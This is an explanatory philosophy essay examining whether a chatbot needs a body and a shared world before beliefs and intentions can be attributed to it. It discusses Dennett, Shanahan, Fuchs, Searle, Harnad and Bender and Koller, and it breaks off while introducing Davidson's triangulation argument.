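# Must an AI System Have a Body in a Shared World Before We Can Attribute Beliefs and Intentions to It?

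## What does the situatedness argument claim?

Defenders of the situatedness argument, a position in the philosophy of mind, hold that a system properly counts as having beliefs, desires and intentions only if it perceives and acts, through a body, in the physical and social world it shares with whoever is describing it. Its ideas come largely from cognitive science and robotics, where talk of embodied minds spread from the mid-1980s. Defenders now direct the argument mainly at chatbots, which are conversational systems built around a language model (a neural network trained to predict text).

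Someone who sees a woman running for a bus can explain her behaviour by saying that she wants to catch it, believes it is about to leave and intends to get on. Philosophers call these intentional states, meaning mental states that are about something, in this case the bus. The term can be confusing because an intention in the ordinary sense of a plan is just one intentional state among many, alongside beliefs, hopes, fears and hunches, as the cognitive scientists Thellman and Ziemke (2019) point out in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*. To attribute an intentional state to something is to describe, explain or predict its behaviour by means of that state. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a long tradition in defining the two most common: a belief represents what things are like, and a desire represents how things are to be, or ranks the ways they might be.

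The person on the pavement can see the woman, the bus and the closing doors. Defenders of the situatedness argument think this shared scene helps justify the explanation, and that talk of belief loses its justification where nothing like it exists.

### Three stances toward one machine

People also attribute intentional states to machines, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of when this works. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered how an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

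From the physical stance, the opponent works out the machine's reply by applying the laws of nature to its physical state, tracing the incoming energy through the circuits until the reply is printed on paper. This would work in principle but would take an impractical amount of labour. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

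An opponent who takes the design stance ignores the physics and reads the program, assuming that each part does its job. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to view this way.

The opponent can still take the intentional stance. She treats the computer as a rational agent and credits it with goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules) and information (where the pieces stand, perhaps also her own weakness for trading knights for bishops). She then works out the most rational move and expects the computer to make it. She can actually make this prediction, though it fails wherever the program plays worse than a rational player would.

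The choice between stances is practical. One person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it, without inconsistency. Dennett thought doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs were misplaced, since he had defined an intentional system only as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The intentional stance still has to be useful. As Thellman and Ziemke note, following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, saying that a thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows the temperature has dropped adds nothing to the ordinary mechanical explanation.

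None of this requires a body like ours, or much of a common life. Dennett went on to imagine creatures on a distant planet that might sense by radar and never run, eat or sleep. He thought observers could still attribute beliefs and desires to them, carrying over from our world only the categories of rationality, perception and action. This seems to count against the situatedness argument, but observer and system still share a chessboard in one of his examples and a landscape with dangers in the other. Observers must identify what in that landscape is good or bad for the creatures before they can attribute any beliefs or desires to them. How far this counts as a shared world depends on what "shared world" means.

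### Bodies, surroundings and worlds

In this argument, embodiment means having a physical body with which to sense and act. Researchers have also used the word much more broadly and much more narrowly. Ziemke, in *Are Robots Embodied?*, distinguishes five notions. On the loosest, a system is embodied if it and its surroundings can disturb each other. A granite outcrop in Antarctica qualifies, because the wind batters the rock and the rock diverts the wind. On the strictest, only living organisms are embodied. Neither notion is useful here, because a chatbot meets the loosest whenever someone types to it and no robot could meet the strictest.

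A system is situated if it engages, through perception and action, with particular surroundings, including other agents and their practices. Situatedness and embodiment can each occur without the other. The course page *Matsushita prototype robot vacuum* quotes two examples from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. An airline reservation system is situated but has no body, while a robot that sprays the same pattern of paint minute after minute has a body but is not situated. Brooks's definition leaves out the social side of situatedness. Lindblom and Ziemke, in *Social Situatedness*, trace this social side to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued in the 1920s that an individual's intelligence develops only within a society and a culture.

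A shared world consists of surroundings that two agents can both perceive, act on and refer to, together with the social practices that go with them. Being in the same place is not enough. Thellman and Ziemke imagine three robots on a busy street, one that detects objects behind walls, one that cannot see through glass and one with roughly human senses. To predict what the second robot will do beside a shop window, a pedestrian on the same street has to work out what it cannot see.

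Finally, grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about. Brooks thought sensors and motors had to supply it, but this is disputed, and the definition leaves open whether anything else could.

These four properties come apart in ordinary cases:

| | Body | Situated in | World shared with us | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lawnmower | Physical | A garden | The lawn and its obstacles, but few of our practices | Sensors and motors |
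| Character in a simulated world | Simulated | The simulation | Only with people who enter through an interface | Links to simulated objects |
| Chatbot | None | A conversation, at most | Disputed | Text that people wrote, if that counts |
| Person writing letters | Physical | The writer's own surroundings | Yes, though the reader sees only paper | Perception, action and language |

The lawnmower has a body and sensors that let it respond to its surroundings, but it mainly lacks a world shared with us. Ziemke (2023) warns in *Understanding Social Robots* that a robot can share our physical environment without sharing our perceptual and social world. The simulated character also has surroundings, but it has no physical body. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) counts an agent as situated if it behaves appropriately for its goals in an environment that limits what it can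 sense and do. By that definition, a "virtual human" in a simulation qualifies just as a robot does.

A letter writer has everything the argument could require, but the reader receives only text, as does someone talking to a chatbot. The reader and writer share a world if that means they could meet and point at the same things, but not if it means they perceive each other now.

### The argument in four premises

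Put as explicitly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Premise 1 (aboutness): Intentional states must answer to the things they are about.
2. Premise 2 (shared world): Attributing intentional states to a system properly requires a world shared with that system.
3. Premise 3 (body): Sharing a world requires a body.
4. Premise 4 (chatbots): Chatbots have no body.
5. Thus: Attributing intentional states to chatbots is improper.

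The conclusion follows from Premises 2, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 1 is offered as the reason for believing Premise 2, so a reader can accept Premise 1 and still reject the argument.

A state "answers to" its object when the object settles whether the state is correct and the agent is apt to revise the state accordingly. The running woman is wrong if the bus is not due to leave for ten minutes, and she will slow down if she sees the driver step off with a coffee. This much is hard to deny, but the philosopher Lisa Miracchi builds a stronger claim on it in a talk summarised in the workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022). She holds that the content of a mental state depends on how the agent is situated in its environment, and that this content causally affects what the agent does. She concludes that nobody can understand how thinking shapes behaviour without looking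 at the agent's situation.

Even if she is right, her argument connects the agent only to its environment, not to an observer. A creature on Dennett's planet could be fully situated in surroundings that no human has ever seen. Premise 2 also requires the agent to share a world with whoever attributes beliefs and intentions to it, and that requirement needs its own defence. The best-known defence comes from the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, who ties the proper use of the word "belief" to creatures that share a world with us.

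Software casts doubt on premise 3, which otherwise looks obvious. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. Its examples of such environments include operating systems and databases, which people also use. If a program and a person can both inspect, change and refer to the same files, they seem to share at least a small world, even though the program has no body. A defender can reply that a file system is too limited to count as a shared world, but then the problem is how limited it is, and the lack of a body is only a symptom of that.

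Premise 4 is a factual claim, and it is true of a chatbot that only exchanges text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a stand-alone language model's production of language is not autonomous behaviour in the richer sense of embodied, situated action that the system itself controls, though the review notes that philosophers contest the precise role of such features. The premise is false of a language model connected to a robot, so even a sound version of the argument would not cover every system built on a language model.

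### Questions that robot research ran together

A lot of the evidence that people bring to this debate comes from experiments on robots, and Thellman and Ziemke complain that researchers in that field kept answering one question with the evidence for another. They separate four:

- The attribution question: which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- The belief question: do people think that robots have minds?
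- The reality question: do robots have minds?
- The intentional stance question: does ascribing mental states to robots help people to predict what they will do?

Donald Duck shows why the answers can differ. When he chases Chip and Dale for stealing his popcorn, viewers explain the chase by his anger and his wish to get the popcorn back, though they know that a drawing has no wishes. With robots, the same person can describe a machine's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when an experimenter asks outright. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, think Dennett's distinction explains this, because people take both the design stance and the intentional stance toward the same machine.

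One of the papers Thellman and Ziemke criticise is *I See What You Mean* (2012), a study of how ascribing intentions to others shapes attention. It holds that whether people take the intentional stance toward an agent depends on whether they believe it has mental states, not on whether it actually has them. Donald Duck is a counterexample to this claim too, because his audience takes the intentional stance toward him without believing that he has mental states.

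Even the belief question has more than two answers. Datteri (2025) lists realism, eliminativism, fictionalism and agnosticism among the attitudes ordinary people may hold toward a robot's mind, so someone who says "it wants to go left" may mean it literally, be playing along, or have no view. Researchers can hold mixed positions too. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, deny that social robots have beliefs and desires in the everyday sense, but still think that treating robots as if they did may make the robots easier to work with.

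In 2019 there was surprisingly little evidence on the usefulness of Dennett's intentional stance. Thellman and Ziemke proposed borrowing the false-belief task from developmental psychology. A participant watches a robot register where an object lies, someone moves the object while the robot is away, and the participant then predicts where the robot will look. To predict the old location, the participant has to keep track of where the robot wrongly takes the object to be, as well as where it is. Datteri (2026) adds that Dennett's stance involves treating a system as rational as well as ascribing mental states to it. People can do either without the other, and Datteri argues that existing studies tend to test only whether people ascribe mental states.

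### When is an attribution justified?

Whether an attribution is justified is a separate question from the other four. A museum visitor who asks a lifelike wax attendant for directions is briefly justified in thinking that it knows the way, although she is wrong. A passer-by who says, without evidence, that a man sitting motionless on a bench is planning his dinner may be right, but only by luck. In 1971 Dennett held that the decision to take the intentional stance is pragmatic and neither right nor wrong in itself, which left little to ask about justification. Defenders of the situatedness argument need justification to depend on more than usefulness, since they conclude that a certain attribution is improper even if it is useful.

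Another doubt about chatbots has nothing to do with bodies. *Can AI systems have free will?* reports the objection that an AI system's outputs may not reflect any stable internal state that functions as a belief. The paper treats this as largely an empirical question and is fairly optimistic about the answer. Someone could raise the same objection about a humanoid robot, or drop it for a chatbot after examining the chatbot's internal workings.

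"Improper" can also mean two different things, depending on whether a shared world is meant to be a constitutive or an evidential condition. A constitutive condition is something a system must have in order to have intentional states at all. An evidential condition is something an observer must know or perceive to be justified in attributing them. For example, a raised temperature is part of what a fever is, while a thermometer reading is evidence of one. If Premise 2 states a constitutive condition, a system that shares no world with us has no beliefs, and saying that it has them is false. If the condition is evidential, the system may have beliefs, but we are not justified in attributing them to it.

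Miracchi's argument bears on the constitutive reading because it concerns what mental content depends on. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher's view, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) sets out, lends some support to the evidential reading. He holds that people usually perceive one another's intentions directly rather than inferring them, because bodily actions express them. If Gallagher is right, an observer who never meets a body lacks the ordinary ground for attributing an intention, though she may still have other grounds.

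One way to get from evidence to constitution is through interpretationists about belief, who hold that a thing has beliefs just in case someone could suitably interpret it as having them. If they are right, whatever a system needs in order to be interpretable, it also needs in order to have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version of the view, on which being interpretable is enough, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions. A shared world could be one of those conditions. But the paper concludes that every viable interpretationist theory already predicts that language agents, its term for a class of artificial systems that produce natural language, have beliefs and desires. Anyone who adds the shared world has to explain what those theories leave out, and it isn't enough to say that the believers we are used to happen to live in our world.

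## Does the word "belief" belong to creatures that share a world with us?

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, approaches the shared-world requirement of Premise 2 through how people use the word "belief". He describes the settings in which people ordinarily talk about belief, without defining it, and argues that a chatbot that only exchanges text is too far from those settings for the word to apply without caveats.

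### Asking how people use a word

Shanahan takes his method from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who distrusted questions such as "What is a belief?" Philosophers who wonder whether chatbots have beliefs usually start with that question and then look for a belief in the chatbot. In everyday life, people say "she believes the shop is shut" and know roughly what to expect of her. Puzzles start when someone uses the word in very different situations as though nothing had changed, or, in Wittgenstein's phrase, when "language goes on holiday". His remedy was to return to everyday use and describe what people do with the word.

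According to Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Wittgenstein emphasised use because a word has a meaning only if its speakers can judge from public evidence whether someone is using it correctly. If a sensation were private in principle, so that nobody else could have evidence of it, a word for it would have no use. For Shanahan, the public evidence includes brains and mechanisms as well as behaviour. For example, someone who hears a scream stops worrying after learning that it was a recording, even though the sound was perfect.

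Shanahan also compares saying that a thermostat thinks it's too cold with saying that ChatGPT thinks Carlos Alcaraz is the Wimbledon champion. Nobody expects to be able to discuss the weather with the thermostat, but people do expect to be able to talk to ChatGPT about tennis, and they can. People argue about chatbots and not about thermostats because chatbots meet many more of the expectations that go with the word "thinks", but Shanahan's case depends on an expectation that they don't meet.

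### The pot across the room

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, illustrates that expectation with a pot. Someone in a kitchen asks a friend whether the pot is full of water. The friend walks over, looks in and says it's empty. If she had thought it was full, she now says otherwise, and she probably acts differently too, for example by filling it. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't go over to the pot and look inside.

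In this sort of scene, a person engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts what she does and says. Shanahan calls it the original home of the word "belief". When the friend says that the pot is empty, anyone else in the kitchen can look and correct her if she is wrong. Wittgenstein used the term "language games" for activities like this, in which words have a role alongside what people do. Shanahan argues that a simple chatbot can't fully take part in the language game of truth because it doesn't inhabit the world that human speakers share.

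Shanahan doesn't offer a history of the word "belief" or a study of how children learn it, so his claim that this is the word's original home rests on readers recognising the scene as a central case. Most probably will. It would be very odd to say that someone believed the pot was full if looking into an empty pot made no difference to anything she said or did. The scene includes a body, a shared kitchen, a means of checking and a person who asked, and it is less clear which of these matters most.

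### From a bare model to a robot

Shanahan arranges systems built on language models in a hierarchy, rather than dividing them into those that have beliefs and those that don't. He argues that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats for systems higher in the hierarchy.

The language model itself, at the bottom, is strictly speaking only a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan accepts that such a model encodes knowledge, but he thinks the idea of belief is inseparable from behaviour, and the bare model has no behaviour.

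A simple conversational agent adds two loops to the language model. The inner loop feeds the model the transcript so far, picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the transcript and repeats until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the system's replies. The resulting system does things that people can try to explain and predict, which Shanahan thinks brings it a little closer to the circumstances in which we ordinarily use the word "belief". He still wouldn't use the word in its full sense, without caveats, exceptions or clarifications, even if the agent conversed as well as a human, because it can't check a claim by going to look in the pot.

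The next addition is image input. Shanahan doesn't say exactly why this helps. One possible reason is that, if the user uploads a photograph of the pot, the answer can depend on that particular pot and not only on what people have written about pots. But the user still decides what the system sees, and if the photograph shows the pot with its lid on, the system can't lift the lid to look inside.

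Some systems also have tools that let them retrieve web pages or run code. Shanahan argues in *Simulacra* that the more ways an agent has to consult the external world, the more literally people can talk about its beliefs. A simple chatbot cannot check its words against anything outside the conversation and revise them, an ability he considers central to belief in the full sense. A chatbot that can search the web could look up last summer's Wimbledon final and withdraw an outdated answer, which is at least similar to looking in the pot.

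Systems with bodies are at the top. The model might receive images from a camera on a robot and control the robot's movements, or do the same for an avatar, a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment like that of a computer game. The robot could cross the kitchen and look into the pot, and the avatar could do so in a simulated kitchen, which a person can enter through a screen or headset.

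Most of these steps come before the system has a body, yet Shanahan thinks that additions such as image input and web searches affect whether the word "belief" fits. If having a body were a strict requirement for belief, they should make no difference. Each step mainly improves the system's ability to find things out and change what it says as a result. A body is a very good way of getting that ability, but Shanahan's hierarchy suggests that there are others.

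He treats desires differently from beliefs and intentions. In *Simulacra*, he considers an assistant that plans on a user's behalf, sends emails and buys things. The emails and purchases are real, so he sees little difference in this narrow setting between playing the part of an agent with intentions and having intentions. But he denies that the assistant has needs or desires of its own, including a desire to help, except in a non-literal sense. It has no body, no personal history and no memory of its own life. He thinks a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might eventually justify talk of desires. So a defender of the situatedness argument can't assume that beliefs, desires and intentions all have the same requirements.

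### What Shanahan doesn't claim

Many readers thought an earlier paper by Shanahan claimed that a chatbot is just a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. *critique of some recent philosophy of llms minds*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, accuses him of making such categorical reductionist statements. It argues that language models use language to interact with the world and learn about it, even if very differently from people.

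Shanahan accepts some of the blame for this reading but rejects the position. In his note of November 2024, he says that he dislikes metaphysical claims about what something "is" or "is not". When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that what a language model says doesn't always make the word "belief" appropriate, even when the same statement from a person would. He is making a claim about how people should talk, to warn them how unlike us these systems are.

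Shanahan also allows loose talk. He might tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows she is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote a paper he has never heard of. This helps both of them make sense of the conversation that follows, and is much easier than describing how the model's weights make one string of characters likely after another. He cites Dennett's intentional stance in support, and the attribution is fine by the practical standard Dennett set in 1971.

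The claims in the four-premise argument are therefore considerably stronger than Shanahan's. If premise 3 requires a physical body, it goes beyond anything he says, since he counts an avatar in a simulated world alongside a robot. The argument's conclusion, that attributing intentional states to chatbots is improper, is also unqualified, whereas he thinks the need for caution is a matter of degree and casual attributions are harmless. He also declines to say what must be true of a system for it to have beliefs, so he isn't offering a constitutive condition.

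This limits how people can use his work to correct others. Suppose a user insists that her chatbot believes she is a computer scientist. Shanahan can tell her that the word "believes" raises expectations the chatbot won't meet, but not that she has the facts about its inner life wrong, because he doesn't think there are any such facts beyond what investigators could discover about its behaviour and workings.

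### Being together in a world

Shanahan's work sounds most like Premise 2 in *Simulacra*, where he says we can't be with a simple conversational agent in a shared world. People who are together can point at the same things, pass objects to each other, arrive and leave together, and look each other in the eye. He calls this an encounter and thinks one must be possible, at least in principle, before it makes sense to debate whether something is conscious.

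The condition is looser than it first looks. A conscious but paralysed patient meets it, because doctors might one day cure her. Shanahan also imagines a featureless white cube found on the Moon. Scientists discover that the cube is running a simulated world with an agent inside, and engineers then work out how to insert an object that a human can control. Meeting the agent through that object would count as an encounter, though the agent has no physical body and has never been in our surroundings. He leaves some cases open, such as a chatbot on a phone that a user carries around, which can talk about whatever she points the camera at.

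But this passage is about consciousness, and Shanahan treats belief differently in the same paper. He says that image input and tools make it more legitimate to say that an agent believes something, but do nothing to make it a candidate for consciousness, because we still can't encounter it. The strict requirement of being together is therefore part of his account of consciousness. Anyone who quotes it in support of Premise 2 needs an independent reason to apply it to belief.

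Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, returns to the bodiless case and is less sure of the answer. He calls a system disembodied if it doesn't interact continuously, through a body located in one place, with a lasting, spatial world that it shares with others who have such bodies. Chatbots are disembodied in this sense even though they run on physical computers. He discusses only systems like the text-only chatbots of early 2024, without images, tools or memory between conversations. He finds a strong case against extending the language of consciousness to such systems, because people first used that language when they were together in a shared world. He also finds a case for extending it, because people in every culture have talked about ghosts, spirits, angels and gods. He doesn't think either case is decisive, and he suggests speaking of such systems poetically,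 as one might use a metaphor that feels true.

Ghosts and gods seem even more relevant to intentional states than to consciousness. People say that an ancestor wants an offering or that a god knows what they did, and listeners don't think the speaker has misunderstood "wants" or "knows", even though these beings lack ordinary bodies. In most stories, however, ghosts and gods are involved in our world. They watch people, slam doors and answer prayers. If traditional talk about spirits is any guide to the limits of these words, it suggests that people fairly easily attribute desires and knowledge to beings without bodies, but usually to beings that share a world with us.

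### Understanding someone

The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs reaches a much stricter conclusion, starting instead from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the point of view of the person having it. *Understanding Sophia?* (Fuchs, 2022) is named after a humanoid robot that makes eye contact and has joked about the English weather on television. Fuchs asks whether we can understand such a machine the way we understand a person.

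Fuchs uses "understanding" to mean taking what someone says as an expression of her intentions, beliefs and feelings, rather than knowing how the machine works or what its sentences mean. When a friend asks for a hammer, the listener has to know what hammers are for and how to hand one over. He also has to recognise that she is addressing him and wants him to understand. Each treats the other as a "you", which lets them share an intention, such as putting up a shelf. Fuchs argues that this kind of understanding presupposes another subject with whom one can share feelings and intentions.

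Fuchs thinks this also answers Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if people couldn't tell it from a human being in a written conversation. Turing argued that anyone who demanded more than good performance would have to doubt other people's minds too. Fuchs replies that we perceive other people from the start as sharing a form of life with us, rather than inferring their minds from their performance. This shared life, which he calls "conviviality", includes birth, growth, the need for food and warmth, and death. Machines don't take part in it, so in his view we can't assume that they have minds as we do with people, however well they perform.

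Fuchs holds that a robot's body doesn't give it experience. In his view, experience arises in organisms that must constantly keep themselves alive through their metabolism, so that things can go well or badly for them, whereas a robot only needs its battery recharged. This requirement is stricter than Premise 3, which a robot could satisfy. But Fuchs doesn't require the other person to be physically present. He says that we can understand a letter, an email or a chat message as someone's utterance, provided that a person actually wrote it.

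Fuchs may well be right about what people presuppose when they understand a friend, but attributing a belief usually takes much less. A detective can work out what a suspect believed without feeling that they share a situation, and Dennett's chess player can predict the computer's moves without taking it for a "you". Fuchs accepts that people take the intentional stance toward non-living things, usually with some awareness that they are speaking "as if". His reasons for denying that such attributions could be literally true are separate from the situatedness argument. He says in a footnote that he takes intentionality to be necessarily tied to conscious experience, and he argues at length that only living things can have experience. Both claims are controversial, and a reader who accepts everything he says about friends and hammers could still reject either.

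### Words that moved

One objection to drawing conclusions from a word's original use is that words can come to apply to new things. "Calculate" once described what people did with counters or a pen, and a "computer" was a person employed to do it. "Memory" was something people and animals had. Today a pocket calculator calculates and a phone has memory, and nobody thinks these uses are mistaken. It is hard to see why "belief" couldn't be extended to machines in the same way.

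Shanahan accepts that the use of words can change. He expects that people may adapt the language of consciousness to new kinds of AI, and he quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1964 that whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision" about whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community. In *Palatable Conceptions* he asks only that people be wary of radically repurposing such words. But if the use of words can change, the fact that "belief" was first used for creatures that share a world with us doesn't show that it should be used only for them. Shanahan needs some way to tell a harmless extension of the word from a misleading one.

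The best reply on his behalf is to look at what people expect once they use the word. People who say that a calculator calculates expect it to get the right answer by a reliable procedure, and it does. "Memory" is slightly different. A phone doesn't reminisce, but the word has in effect acquired a second sense, the storage and retrieval of data, and hardly anyone confuses the two.

The word "belief" can easily cause confusion when applied to a chatbot. When we say that someone believes a pot is full, we expect her to notice the pot when it matters and to change her mind if she looks and finds it empty. A text-only chatbot can say everything she would say, in the same tone, but it can't look, and the conversation may not reveal this. That is a good reason for caution, regardless of where the word came from.

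Fuchs would add that even a successful extension of a word can do damage. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who warned in 1966 that ambiguous words help people describe artefacts in terms of human functions and then describe human functions in terms of the artefacts. "Memory" may be an example, since people now speak of storing and retrieving their own memories as if these were files. The warning is fair, but to show that a machine cannot have beliefs, Fuchs has to rely on his account of living things.

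But the reply that helps Shanahan also counts against Premise 3. If people should withhold the word "belief" from a chatbot because it can't check and correct what it says, they should be more willing to apply the word to any system that can, whether or not it has a body. Shanahan's hierarchy already suggests this.

Other followers of Wittgenstein would object that checking isn't the important part either. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also starts from language games, but he holds that language models lack a certain standing among people. When someone asserts something, others can challenge her and ask for her reasons, and she bears the consequences if they stop trusting her. Fenoglio argues that no design could give a system this standing, because it depends on the system's place in a social practice and not on its abilities. He says explicitly that the problem isn't a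 lack of embodied skill, so on his view a robot that walked over and looked in the pot would lack this standing as much as a chatbot does. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in the practice.

The kitchen scene fits Fenoglio's account about as well as it fits Shanahan's. The friend looks in the pot, and she is also accountable to the person who asked. If she says it's full when it's empty, he can complain. We can't tell from how people use the word which of these is essential to belief and which just happens to be present whenever human beings talk to each other. Shanahan and Fenoglio both need a further argument that goes beyond examples of ordinary usage.

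The pot is also a rather favourable example for Shanahan because it concerns a perceptual belief, which an agent can form only if it has some way of perceiving its surroundings. People also believe that 17 is prime and that Rome once had emperors, and they don't settle those questions by looking around a room. Shanahan could say that even these beliefs belong only to creatures who can check things in general, which a chatbot can't do. That may be right, but it is a much broader claim than the pot example can support. The example gives us good reason not to say that a text-only chatbot believes the pot in front of us is full, but far less reason to deny that it believes 17 is prime.

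## Does thinking about things require physical contact with them?

Shanahan's pot example is a guide to using the word "belief", and he declines to say what a system must have in order to have beliefs. Others who have tried to say start from something like Premise 1, that intentional states must answer to the things they are about. They ask what could connect a state inside a creature or machine to a thing outside it. If only physical contact can connect them, a system that has dealt only with text has no beliefs about pots, however well it talks about them.

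### A man in a room, then in a robot

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that running a program can't supply this connection. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he discussed a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't say. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story.

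Searle imagines himself locked in a room with no knowledge of Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Without telling him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. He becomes so good at this that his answers look just like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer following such rules does, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand anything either.

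Some critics said that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the scrap paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Other critics gave what Searle calls the robot reply, which is very close to the situatedness argument. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk about and hammer nails. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the idea is that an agent comes to understand symbols through its causal relations to the things they apply to. Searle first points out that these critics have conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the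 Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and just follows the rules. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states at all.

This answer is weaker than it looks. The robot's defenders said that the robot would understand Chinese, because its symbols depend on hamburgers and nails, and never said that a man inside it would. Having the man memorise everything doesn't work so well here, because he can't memorise the camera or the hamburger in front of it. If he took over the robot's whole job, he would get a certain symbol whenever he saw a hamburger, and he might well begin to work out what the symbol stood for.

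Even if Searle is right, his view gives little support to the situatedness argument. He would deny that a chatbot has beliefs, but he would say the same about a robot running the same kind of program, however much of our world it shared. He thinks that intentional states depend on the causal powers of brains or on equivalent powers. He regards it as an empirical question whether Martians with a different chemistry, or some future artefact, could have such powers.

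Searle also distinguishes whether we would be justified in attributing intentional states to a robot from whether it has them. He agrees that if a robot behaved just like a human being and we knew nothing more about it, it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute intentional states to it. But he thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He treats a human-like body and human-like behaviour as fallible evidence of a mind.

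### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle about symbols but was much more hopeful about robots. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads her only to other strings, so she never finds out what any of them means. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very difficult but possible, because she could draw on her first language and her experience of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts.

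Harnad adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help the first-language learner. In 1990 he was only ruling out a possible objection, but the footnote comes close to describing how developers now train language models.

In Harnad's solution, someone who looks at horses forms sensory copies of the shapes they cast on her retinas, which let her tell one horse from another. From these copies she learns to pick out the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and she can then attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this learning, given examples and feedback about their names. Once she has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, she can learn "zebra" from a description, as a horse with stripes. "Zebra" gets its grounding from the other two words, and she could recognise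 a zebra the first time she saw one.

Even Harnad doesn't require people to have contact with everything they can think about. They need sensory contact with enough things to give meaning to a basic stock of words, and they can build the meanings of other words from those. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, he calls the two routes direct and indirect grounding. He also contrasts Turing's conversational test with a stricter version, which a machine passes only if it also matches what people can do with their senses and bodies.

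Harnad's proposal requires sensors, and he expects action to matter too, although he sets motor skills aside in the 1990 paper. But the proposal doesn't require other agents, so a robot alone on Mars could learn to sort rocks, name them and combine the names into descriptions. If Harnad is right, his proposal supports something like Premise 3 (body) of the situatedness argument but not Premise 2 (shared world).

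It isn't obvious that Harnad's symbol grounding problem applies to language models. He raised it for systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he exempted neural networks as long as they weren't meant to be symbol systems. A language model is a neural network that represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, stress that Harnad was aiming only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's criticism also covers neural networks. But Harnad trusted networks because he expected them to learn names from sensory input. A network trained only on text has never had that input, and it would be odd if storing words as numbers were enough to avoid the problem.

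### The octopus on the cable

Thirty years after Harnad, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They argue that a system trained only on form, the marks or sounds of a language, cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at finding patterns, and in time it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It also notices which words appear in similar places. But it has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in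 one islander's place. Small talk goes well. Then an angry bear chases the other islander, who has two sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

Today's chatbots easily give advice about bears and sticks, so the story now looks wrong as a prediction about what text-trained systems could do. Bender and Koller could reply that chatbots have learned from a great deal of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two people's chat. They could add that the bear was never essential, since on their view the octopus already meant nothing by its words during the small talk. A chatbot's good advice doesn't refute that view, but its defenders can no longer support it by pointing to an obvious failure.

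In *Going Whole Hog*, a book arguing that ChatGPT has a full range of mental states, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think the octopus is held to an absurd standard, because people constantly use words for things they couldn't identify. Cappelen and Dever borrow an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone is completely wrong about who the logician Kurt Gödel was but is still talking about Gödel when she uses his name. She would fail to pick him out of a row of photographs, but nobody would conclude that the name meant nothing when she used it.

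This is a good objection to the test with the row of objects. But it doesn't answer the other half of the story, because someone who is confused about Gödel has met plenty of people, while the octopus has never encountered any of the things it has words for.

### Two people and a table

Harnad, Searle, and Bender and Koller all ask how one system could have thoughts about its surroundings, and their answers don't involve an observer. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought a second creature was essential for having such thoughts. He developed the argument in essays beginning with "Rational Animals" in 1982 and called it triangulation, after the surveyor's method of locating an object by sighting it from two places.

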